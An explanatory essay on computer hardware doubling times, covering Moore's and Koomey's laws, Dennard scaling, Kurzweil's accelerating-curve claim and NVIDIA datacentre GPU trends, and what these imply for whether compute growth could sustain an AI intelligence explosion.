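# Hardware doubling times and whether compute growth could sustain an intelligence explosion

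## Doubling times, computing power and the idea of an intelligence explosion

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a machine can perform or that a task uses. For several decades after the Second World War, the performance of computers and the work they did per unit of electricity both doubled about every eighteen months. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, so that advances that would have taken years arrive within months. More compute has generally meant better AI, so people who think about intelligence explosions have long asked whether computer chips improve fast enough to sustain one.

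Whether compute growth could sustain an intelligence explosion depends a good deal on which trend one measures. It is hard to tell whether doubling every eighteen months is fast or slow without knowing what doubles and how many doublings the explosion needs.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year. It then always takes the same time to double, whatever size it has reached. If g is the yearly growth as a decimal, the doubling time in years is

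T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. In the other direction, g = 2^(1/T) − 1. A doubling time of 18 months (T = 1.5) gives 2^0.667 = 1.59, or growth of 59% a year. A doubling time of 24 months gives 41%. Growth of 49% a year gives 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Time to grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
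| 41% | 24 months | 32× | 6.6 years |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 54× | 5.8 years |
| 59% | 18 months | 102× | 5.0 years |
| 150% (2.5×) | 9 months | about 9,500× | 2.5 years |
| 900% (10×) | 3.6 months | 10 billion× | 1 year |

The difference between doubling times of 18 and 24 months compounds to a factor of three over a decade. The last column uses orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings.

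Two mistakes are common when calculating doubling times. The first is to divide 70 by the percentage growth, a banker's shortcut that works for interest rates but gives 1.2 years for yearly growth of 59%, when the right answer is 1.5. The second is to read the slope of a line fitted to logarithms as the yearly growth rate. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of chip performance over time. If the slope of such a line is b, the yearly growth is e^b − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / b. For one of their measures the slope is about 0.48, so the yearly growth is 62% rather than 48%.

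When two trends combine, their growth factors multiply and their doublings add. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year and spending grows 2.5-fold a year, total compute grows 3.75-fold a year. That is about 1.91 doublings a year, with 0.58 from cheaper compute and 1.32 from higher spending.

### Five quantities behind one name

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. People have since applied the name "Moore's law" to several other trends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses it for growth in compute per dollar and mentions transistor density only as the historical meaning. At least five quantities need to be distinguished.

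Transistors per chip is the number of switches on a piece of silicon, which doesn't by itself determine speed. Performance is the number of operations per second. The usual figure for AI chips is peak performance, the maximum listed in the specification. It means little without the precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, because fewer bits allow more operations per second. Performance per watt is performance divided by electrical power, and performance per dollar is performance divided by purchase price. Total compute is the combined performance of all chips, so it can grow when companies buy more chips, even if no chip improves.

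These quantities grow at different rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues give figures for NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, from 2007 to 2025. For total compute, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks the combined computing power of the AI chips that companies sell each quarter.

| Quantity | Example of a growth rate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per chip | 41% a year (Moore's 1975 estimate) | 2 years |
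| Performance | 62% a year, all datacentre GPUs, 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.4 years |
| Performance per watt | 55% a year, each year's top GPUs, 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.6 years |
| Performance per dollar | 41% a year, all datacentre GPUs, 16-bit, prices not adjusted for inflation (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2.0 years |
| Total compute | 2.5× a year, AI chips sold per quarter since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 9 months |

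Performance has grown faster than performance per dollar because prices have risen. Release prices rose 14.8% a year, and dividing the annual growth factor for performance, 1.623, by 1.148 gives 1.414, very close to the 40.8% annual growth in performance per dollar that Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted directly. Over ten years, their trends multiply the performance of a single chip by about 127 and the performance a fixed budget buys by about 31. Both numbers are correct, so hardware progress can be made to look fast or slow by citing only one of them.

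### Good's argument and its modern form

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its classic form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good concluded that the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes a condition that writers often omit, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

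Quotations on organism.earth show that Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Good also expected the machine to need a great many operations running in parallel, even if its circuits pulsed a million times faster than the brain, and AI chips now work this way.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's 1965 argument relies on an unstated assumption that each machine can design the next and the process can repeat. Even if it can, Good's premises don't determine how fast capability would grow. If every machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each design takes the same time as the last, capability grows exponentially. If each design instead takes twice as long as the last, capability still rises without end, but progress soon becomes too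 slow to call an explosion.

Current definitions of an intelligence explosion mention speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, set no threshold because they consider any exact figure fairly arbitrary. They also allow for an explosion without continuing acceleration, in which AI replaces human researchers and progress becomes much faster, then stays at the new pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study software alone, so they use a narrower definition, explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. The choice of definition affects how much hardware would have to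 improve, since a single jump to a faster pace requires much less improvement than a long run of ever-shorter doublings.

Takeoff is the transition from AI that matches human AI researchers to AI that far surpasses them. It can last months or decades, and a fast takeoff is called an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues define the endpoint as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

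### Why compute matters to an explosion

AI research uses compute in three ways. Developers use it to train models, and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Researchers use it to run experiments, since they often cannot tell whether an idea works without trying it. Once AI systems can do research themselves, compute will also determine how many can work at the same time.

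That last use has no counterpart in human research, where a faster computer does not create more scientists. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

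This rough estimate assumes that expert-level AI would take no more computing power to run than today's systems. Its weakest part is probably the number of tokens counted as a day's work, which is why the range is wide. Twenty million copies would not produce 20 million people's worth of discoveries, since many would duplicate each other's work and all of them would need compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu account for that need in their model, where research effort depends on both the labour and the compute available for research. Still, the estimate shows why better chips could matter so much, because doubling what each chip delivers in practice doubles the workforce if the number of chips and the software stay the same.

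Better software can do the same. If a new method lets a model run on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Ord writes this as L = C × A, where L is AI labour, C is compute and A is the efficiency with which AI uses it. Effective compute applies the same idea to AI development in general, multiplying compute by the efficiency of the software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes it as a count of operations that allows for each one becoming "more potent" as algorithms improve.

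Genewein and colleagues calculate the annual growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. In doublings per year, compute per dollar contributes 0.58, spending 1.32 and algorithmic efficiency 1.58.

The tenfold figure is sensitive to the estimates used for both algorithms and hardware. Genewein and colleagues themselves cite an estimate of 6 times a year for algorithms, which would raise the product to 22.5. Their hardware factor of 2.5 describes growth in spending over the past decade, whereas Epoch AI's 2.5 describes growth in the chips' computing power since 2024, which already includes improvements in the chips. If Epoch AI's figure covers all hardware growth and algorithms contribute a factor of 3, effective compute grows only 7.5 times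 a year. The doubling time is therefore between about 2.7 and 4.1 months, depending on assumptions about which reasonable people differ.

### A steady trend or a trend that speeds up

Arguments about hardware and intelligence explosions often conflate two questions: whether a steady trend in compute could supply the growth an explosion needs, and whether AI could speed up that trend.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that a step in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or ten doublings. If compute doubles every eighteen months and nothing else improves, such a step takes fifteen years. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it takes three. In both cases, each step takes as long as the last because the growth rate is constant. The steps would come closer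 together only if the doubling time shrank.

A steady trend could still cause the single jump to a faster pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) multiply the growth of effective training compute by the growth of the compute that runs AI systems. They find that the product is growing at least 600 times faster than all the human labour that goes into technological progress, though I would not rely heavily on that figure. If AI systems became good substitutes for researchers, the world's research effort would start growing at something like the AI rate.

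Multiplying the two treats a better-trained model as if it were a proportionally larger workforce. Chan and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model and call it potentially questionable.

AI could speed up the hardware trend by helping to design better chips. Those chips would run more and better AI systems, which would then design the next chips sooner. Growth of this kind is faster than exponential, because the yearly percentage itself rises. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around the turn of the century wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law. Human engineers produced the past doubling times, so neither a short doubling time today nor a slowing trend can settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming. That depends on how much progress extra research labour produces, and how long a better chip takes to reach the machines that design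 its successor.

Chips are only part of the feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues distinguish AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI and robots that build more chips. Improved software can be used in further research almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build. An explosion might therefore begin in software and require little hardware growth at first.

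To judge whether compute growth could sustain an intelligence explosion, we need to know where the eighteen-month doubling figure came from, why the trend slowed, how fast AI chips improve now, and how much compute growth comes from better chips rather than larger purchases. We also need to know how fast the doublings would have to arrive, whether AI researchers could speed up chip progress, how long it takes before each better chip helps to make the next, and how many doublings physics still allows. The last question is whether software could sustain an explosion while chips improve slowly.

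## Where the eighteen-month figure comes from and why it slowed

The eighteen-month figure is a doubling time for computing speed, and it came from one of Gordon Moore's colleagues. Moore's own two forecasts were about the number of components on a chip, and neither gave a doubling time of eighteen months. Later measurements showed that speed did double in close to eighteen months, as did the work that computers do per unit of electricity. Both trends slowed around 2000, mainly because chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage.

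### Moore's two forecasts

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) estimates the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Adding components spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also creates more places for defects, so fewer of the chips work. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 and found that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

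Moore based his projection on little evidence. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalled that his trend line started with a single transistor from 1959 and ended with a laboratory device of about sixty components in 1965, with a few commercial circuits in between. From these six doublings in six years, he projected ten more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015), Moore later said that he had "blindly extrapolated" the trend.

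Moore's forecast held up better than he expected. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he asked what had caused the growth since 1959. The largest chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser. Together these account for a factor of 640, but the number of components had grown about 65,000-fold, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore attributed it to "device and circuit cleverness", which mostly meant removing wasted space between components. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four.

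His two-year figure follows from this breakdown. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, 32 is 5 and 100 is 6.6, which makes 16 doublings in 16 years. Without the factor of 100 from cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain, or one every 1.7 years. Moore rounded cleverness's share up to half, which gives one doubling every two years. Koomey, Berard and colleagues report in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that the number of transistors on microprocessors doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006, so the unrounded figure of 1.7 years would have been slightly closer.

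Moore expected yearly doublings to continue until about 1980 because Intel was developing several larger memory chips of a new type. Those chips lost data when stray radiation hit them, so Intel dropped them, and the doublings slowed immediately, earlier than he had predicted.

### The colleague who said eighteen months

"I never said 18 months", Moore told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997). In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) credited the number to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House had turned the forecast about components into one about processor performance, which he decided would grow a little faster. Smaller components also switch faster, so a chip gains performance from their speed as well as their number.

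House's 18-month figure requires only a modest gain from faster switching. Doubling every 24 months is half a doubling a year, and doubling every 18 months is two-thirds, so faster switching has to supply the remaining sixth of a doubling, or about 12% a year. Moore's chart of Intel processors from 1971 to 2003 showed performance growing about 50% a year, or doubling every 20 months, which makes House's figure slightly optimistic.

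According to a passage on Slashdot (2003), the eighteen-month version became popular at the start of the 1990s, and during that decade people also began to apply it to computing power at a fixed cost. People soon attributed the figure to Moore. *Extending Moore's Law*, a US government web page, attributed an eighteen-month doubling to the 1965 paper, which contains no such figure. A 2011 Technology Review article, which Koomey quoted in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, still described it as Moore's observation. The misattribution also makes Moore's data on component counts look like evidence about speed or price.

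Moore's law also influenced the trend it described. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of it as "the only stable ruler" that companies can rely on, and chip engineers used it to set their targets. According to Moore, the industry for many years introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. When companies recognised the pattern, they tried to get ahead of one another by moving to a two-year cycle. So the doubling time partly reflects how hard companies chose to work, and it could change when their incentives did.

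### Nordhaus's measure of computing power

Checking a claim about speed over several decades requires a measure that works for very different machines. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles price and performance data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to microprocessors. It measures computing power relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

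No single test suits all 253 devices, so Nordhaus joined several together. For machines up to the Second World War, he used the time they took to add, since commercial machines did little else. From then until about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight that also accounted for properties such as memory and word size. For later computers, he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of demanding programs. The result therefore depends on how consistent the tests are where one replaces another, and it leaves out improvements in software. Nordhaus found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the standard used. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 45, which is only 5.5 doublings out of more than forty.

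Progress was far from steady. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an early version of the study, found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, or one doubling every 30 years. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by 55% a year, doubling every 1.6 years. Nordhaus defines real computer power as the inverse of the real cost of computation in a chart reproduced in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*. His 55% is therefore closer to growth in performance per dollar than to growth in the speed of a typical machine.

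### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, set out to add electricity to Nordhaus's data. The resulting study from 2011, which Microsoft and Intel funded, defines efficiency as

computations per kilowatt-hour = computations per hour at full load / kilowatt-hours used in that hour

This is performance per watt in different units. Most of the performance figures came from Nordhaus, and Koomey and colleagues added 40 machines for which they had measurements of both power and performance. An earlier version, *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009), explains that they used only measured power because estimates would have introduced much larger errors than the adjustments needed to put the added machines on Nordhaus's performance scale. A different benchmark for those adjustments would have changed the performance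 figures by between −8% and +20%, and 20% is only about a quarter of a doubling.

The measurements for the earliest machines came from surveys that the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories published in the 1950s and 1960s. Many later measurements required finding an old computer and plugging it in. The slides in Koomey (2010), *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, list where this happened, including Microsoft's computer archives and Koomey's in-laws' basement. For portable computers, he subtracted the screen's power use.

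The doubling times come from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of efficiency, as Del Sozzo and colleagues did for AI chips. For all computers from 1946 to 2009, efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, or grew 56% a year. Over those 63 years, that makes 40 doublings, roughly a trillionfold improvement. For personal computers from 1975 to 2009, efficiency doubled every 1.52 years and performance every 1.50 years. People now call the efficiency trend Koomey's law.

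The two results for personal computers imply that their power consumption hardly changed. Power is performance divided by efficiency, so it grew by 1/1.50 − 1/1.52, or about 0.009 doublings a year. That is about 23% over 34 years, during which performance grew more than six-million-fold. The estimate is rough because both doubling times are rounded, but it shows that the gains in speed came almost entirely from better efficiency.

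The trend described by Koomey's law began before the microchip. Energy efficiency doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958, when computers used vacuum tubes. Heat made tubes fail, so designers had a strong reason to reduce power. The smaller tubes and lower currents that made computers faster also saved electricity. Efficiency jumped with the switch to transistors, then improved more slowly while manufacturers still wired transistors together one by one. The straight line from 1946 to 2009 therefore covers several technologies that improved at different rates.

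### Why speed and efficiency rose together

For microchips, the reason is a method of shrinking transistors that Robert Dennard and his team at IBM described in 1974. Moore had already seen the main idea in 1965, when he wrote that shrinking a circuit let it run faster "for the same power per unit area". Dennard's team worked out how the voltage also had to change.

Suppose that engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by k, and divide the voltage by k too. Part of a transistor works as a capacitor, a small store of electric charge that has to fill or empty each time the transistor switches. Its capacitance is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of its insulating layer. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k. The energy of a switch is proportional to

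capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance contributes a factor of 1/k and voltage squared a factor of 1/k², so each switch uses k³ times less energy.

The smaller transistor is also faster. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field that pushes the electrons stays the same, and the electrons have less far to go. The clock, which sets the pace at which the processor works, can therefore run k times faster. And k² times as many transistors fit on the same area. The power that each square millimetre uses changes by

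k² (transistors) × k (switches per second) × 1/k³ (energy per switch) = 1

The chip uses the same power and gives off the same heat, but performs k³ times as many switches per second. If computing performance grows in proportion to switching, speed and efficiency both rise by a factor of k³.

With k = 1.4, the number of transistors in a given area roughly doubles, since 1.4² is 1.96. Efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4³, or 2.74, which is 1.46 doublings. If a new generation arrives every two years, efficiency doubles every 1.4 years.

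That is close to Koomey's figure for personal computers, but partly by luck. Moore said in 2003 that generations had historically taken three years, and that two had become normal only recently. At three years per generation, ideal scaling doubles efficiency only every 2.1 years. Voltage also didn't fall with each generation, as ideal scaling requires. In Moore's account, it dropped in steps, from 12 volts to 5 and then to about 3. Some of the gain before 2000 must therefore have come from better circuits and processor designs. Dennard scaling explains why faster chips did not need more power, but it can't by itself account for the eighteen-month pace.

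### What changed when voltage stopped falling

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, it has to turn on at a lower voltage too, and lowering that threshold makes the leakage grow exponentially. Current also escapes through insulating layers that are only a few molecules thick. In 2003 Moore described the power lost to leakage as "a steep exponential" and suspected that voltage could not fall much below one volt, though he added that he had been wrong about many other limits.

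If dimensions keep shrinking while the voltage stays constant, only the drop in capacitance reduces the energy of a switch, so energy falls by a factor of k instead of k³. With k = 1.4 per two-year generation, efficiency doubles 0.485 times per generation, and its doubling time rises to 4.1 years. The table gives the change per generation.

| Quantity (k = 1.4) | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock still speeds up | Voltage and clock both fixed |
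| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per area | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| Clock speed | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Energy per switch | 0.36× | 0.71× | 0.71× |
| Power per area | 1× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| Doubling time of performance per watt | 1.4 years | 4.1 years | 4.1 years |

The pattern in the third column could not continue, because power per area would double with each generation and after ten years a chip would give off 29 times as much heat per square millimetre. Chipmakers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. These had risen 400-fold, from about 5 million cycles a second in the 1981 IBM PC to about 2 billion in processors in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. They then levelled off at around 3.5 billion. Had the earlier rate continued, they would have passed 40 billion by 2010.

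A processor's speed depends on both its clock speed and how much work it does in each cycle, but clock speed had grown most reliably. Manufacturers turned to putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. In a 2016 article for Electronic Design, Koomey and Sam Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, reported that multiple cores and similar changes had not kept either performance or efficiency growing at its historical rate.

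Extra cores help only when a task can be split. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the gain. If that part takes 10% of the time, 16 cores make the program 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Training and running AI models consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which can be split efficiently among the thousands of small processing units in the graphics chips that AI uses. AI was therefore hurt much less than ordinary software when clock speeds stopped rising.

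Leaving voltage and clock fixed only partly solves the heat problem. In the last column, power per area still rises by 40% per generation, so designers have to improve cooling, leave part of the chip idle or make its circuits more energy-efficient. If a chip's power budget is fixed, its performance can grow only as fast as its performance per watt.

### The slowdown that Koomey measured

The data in Koomey's 2011 article contained the slowdown, but the article did not report it. Koomey later examined the years after 2000 separately. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he found that efficiency at full load had doubled every 2.6 years, and he linked the change to the end of Dennard scaling. AMD's figures for 2008 to 2016 matched this trend almost exactly. *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”* (Koomey, 2015) gave a doubling time of 2.7 years. Tests of servers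 from 2009 to 2016, which the Electronic Design article also covers, gave 2.9 years.

All of these are slower than the old eighteen months, but faster than the 4.1 years that the simple calculation predicts for a fixed voltage. A doubling time of 2.6 years means an improvement of 1.70 times every two years. Shrinking by k = 1.4 would account for a factor of 1.4, leaving a factor of 1.22 to explain. Reducing the voltage by 9% per generation would be enough, compared with the 29% that Dennard's recipe requires. Better designs and materials could have supplied the same factor without any change in voltage. In 2003, for example, Moore described an experimental insulator that cut leakage about a hundredfold. We can't tell from the measurements how much each of these causes contributed, but the results are consistent with Dennard scaling having mostly failed and engineers having recovered part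 of the loss by other means.

Efficiency that doubles every eighteen months grows roughly a hundredfold in a decade. At the slower doubling times of 2.6 and 2.9 years, it grows by factors of 14 and 11. AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* (2018) rounds the newer doubling time to 2.5 years, which gives a factor of 16.

Koomey and Naffziger also reported a measure that had hardly slowed at all. Most laptops work at full load only 1–2% of the time, so they looked at efficiency in typical use, which counts the electricity that a computer uses while idle or asleep. For AMD's notebook chips it doubled about every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016, and they projected 1.5 years for the whole period from 2008 to 2020. Anyone who wanted to show that Koomey's law was still alive could cite these numbers. But the gains came from wasting less power when there was nothing to do, and they run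 out as idle power approaches zero. For a datacentre that keeps its chips busy with AI work, efficiency at full load is the better guide. (AI chips have improved faster than general-purpose processors did in this period, partly because they changed the precision of their arithmetic.)

### How the choice of years changes the answer

The 2011 study's line fitted the data extremely well. According to Koomey's slides, its R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.983 for all computers and 0.970 for personal computers. These high values mainly reflect how much efficiency grew, and they don't prove that the rate was constant. A doubling time of 2.6 years instead of 1.57 between 2000 and 2009 leaves efficiency 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five, below the long-run trend. That gap is small compared with the factor of a trillion that the whole graph covers, and machines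 from the same year already differed by a factor of two or three.

A made-up example shows how easily a trend line fitted over a long period can hide a change in growth rate. In it, efficiency doubles every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards, and the data points are spread evenly over time. The slope of a least-squares line is then a weighted average of the two growth rates, with a weight of 3f² − 2f³ on the later rate, where f is the share of the fitted period that falls after 2000.

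| Years in the fit | Share of years after 2000 | Weight of the slower rate | Fitted doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946–2009 | 14% | 6% | 1.54 years |
| 1975–2009 | 26% | 17% | 1.62 years |
| 1990–2009 | 47% | 46% | 1.86 years |
| 2000–2009 | 100% | 100% | 2.60 years |

Every row uses the same data. Someone who starts in 1946 would conclude that growth had not changed, although it had slowed by more than 40% nine years before the data end. The earlier version of Koomey's study predicted that the trends would continue for at least five to ten years, but according to his later analysis, the efficiency trend had already broken by then. Moore similarly misjudged speed. In February 2003, he saw "no sign of decelerating" in his chart of processor performance, just as clock speeds were levelling off.

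Moving the start of a trend by a few years changes the doubling time much less if there is no break in between. The 2009 version of Koomey's study started the personal computer trend in 1981, with the IBM PC, and found doubling times of 1.45 years for performance and 1.49 for efficiency. Starting in 1975, with the Altair 8800 kit, gave 1.50 and 1.52. The start date matters much more in Nordhaus's data because of the large break around the Second World War. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002) put growth since 1900 at 30–35% a year, a doubling every 2.3 to 2.6 years, compared with 1.6 years if one starts in 1940.

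A trend fitted to a short period can also mislead, because a few unusual machines can change the slope. It is better to choose the period based on what could have changed the rate. For processors, there is a physical reason to expect a break after 2000, so a fit that combines the years before and after it is a poor guide to future growth.

### Kurzweil's shrinking doubling time

The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that, over long periods, the doubling time itself keeps getting shorter. His best-known chart, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, plots the calculations per second that a thousand dollars could buy from 1900 onwards, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line bends upwards. If he were right, hardware would supply the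 ever-shorter doublings of an intelligence explosion without any help from AI researchers.

In 2023 an extension of the chart added the AMD RX 7600, a graphics card that cost $270 and could perform 21.4 trillion operations a second at 32-bit precision. The card lay close to the old curve. A new curve, fitted by eye, implied that performance per dollar was then doubling every 0.93 years and might improve about a thousandfold by 2030. Steady exponential growth at the rates found in other studies would give about a tenfold improvement.

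The argument for trusting the curve is that each technology starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so a fit to recent years captures only the current technology and may miss the next one. This is a reasonable objection to short fits. For example, anyone who had extrapolated the progress of mechanical calculators from 1900 to 1940 would have been badly wrong about what followed.

But the thousandfold projection requires a doubling time shorter than 0.93 years. At that constant rate, performance per dollar would grow about 185-fold in seven years. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so the doubling time would have to average 0.7 years and fall to about seven months by 2030.

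A simpler possible explanation for the bend is the choice of curve. Suppose that performance per dollar doubled every 30 years from 1900 to 1940 and every 1.58 years from then until 2023, roughly the two rates that Nordhaus found on either side of the break. Growth in this example speeds up only once, in 1940. But a parabola fitted to the logarithm of these numbers has an apparent doubling time of about 1.1 years in 2023, and that time keeps falling afterwards. The parabola has to bend to fit the break, and because it is smooth, it keeps bending after 1940. Kurzweil's type of curve is not a parabola, but it has the same weakness, so the choice of curve could explain most of the difference between 1.58 years and 0.93.

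A better test is whether doubling times have kept getting shorter since electronic computers arrived. The evidence up to about 2000 partly supports Kurzweil. Nordhaus's data, as AI Impacts reads it, implies a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or a doubling every 1.2 years, which is faster than the average since 1940. After 2000 the evidence goes against him. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's datacentre chips doubled only every 2.0 years between 2007 and 2025, and adjusting the prices for inflation would shorten that only slightly. Growth in computations per kilowatt-hour slowed too, from a doubling every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era to one every 2.6 years after 2000.

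One cheap graphics card does little to change this, especially since large AI models also need a lot of memory and fast connections between chips, which peak performance per dollar doesn't measure. The history looks more like a huge jump around the Second World War, a further acceleration late in the twentieth century and then a slowdown. A new kind of hardware could bring another jump, but Kurzweil's curve is not a good reason to expect one by 2030.

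## Measuring how fast AI chips improve today

The estimated doubling time for AI chips depends on the choice of chips, metric and years. Reasonable choices give estimates from 1.3 to 3.4 years, even using only NVIDIA's published specifications.

### The record of NVIDIA's datacentre chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 datacentre GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. They left out gaming cards and desktop workstation chips so that changes in the mix of products would not look like progress. They measured speed by peak performance and electricity use by rated power, which is the heat a chip's cooling system has to remove. They also recorded memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip's processor and its memory.

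They fitted their trend lines twice, once to all 102 chips and once to the top chip of each year. To find the top chips, they averaged peak performance at 64, 32 and 16 bits and kept only chips with a known price, which left 18.

| Quantity | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, top chip of each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit performance | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit performance | 1.67 years | 1.52 years |
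| 64-bit performance, chips with many 64-bit units | 2.05 years | 2.0 years |
| 64-bit performance, chips with few 64-bit units | 3.79 years | – |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Release price | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Rated power | about 15 years | 8.45 years |

The top chips gained speed faster than the rest, but their prices and power use also rose faster. Their 16-bit performance grew 68.7% a year and their power use grew 8.6%. Their performance per watt therefore doubled every 1.57 years, which matches Koomey's long-run figure for computers in general.

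Precision makes a large difference because the circuits for each kind of arithmetic share limited space on the chip. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI models work well with far fewer bits, so NVIDIA has been giving more of the space to low-precision circuits. Its 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. By 2025, AMD's best chip was 63 times faster than NVIDIA's at 64 bits, though the two were nearly equal at 16 bits. Part of NVIDIA's progress at 16 bits therefore came from giving up 64-bit performance.

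Since 2020, NVIDIA's chips have been able to skip some multiplications by zero, which doubles their peak performance if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Including this speedup shortens the 16-bit doubling time from 1.43 to 1.27 years. Many models don't have zeros in this pattern, so the figures without the speedup are a better guide.

### How much came from one-time gains

NVIDIA's early datacentre chips had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic. Software had to emulate it on the 32-bit units, which saved no time, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit figures for those years. The Pascal generation introduced native 16-bit hardware in 2016. A year later, the Volta generation added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one step. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, whereas each of the first Tensor Cores did 64 of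 each. Together, the two changes raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

This jump explains much of the 1.57-year figure. The 2007 chip delivered about 0.002 trillion operations per second per watt, and the 2025 chip delivered about 2.05 trillion, roughly 1,000 times as many. That is ten doublings in 18 years. A tenfold jump accounts for 3.3 of them if it left power unchanged, leaving 6.7 doublings, or one every 2.7 years.

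The fitted line gives almost the same answer, but only if one allows for when the jump happened. A jump near the middle of the period tilts a fitted line about 1.5 times as much as its size alone would suggest. Its contribution to the slope is

3.3 doublings × 1.5 / 18 years = 0.28 doublings a year

The measured growth rate is 0.64 doublings a year, or one doubling every 1.57 years. Subtracting the jump from native 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores leaves 0.36 doublings a year, or one every 2.8 years. That jump therefore accounts for over two-fifths of the measured growth rate, and without it AI chips improved about as slowly as ordinary processors did after 2000.

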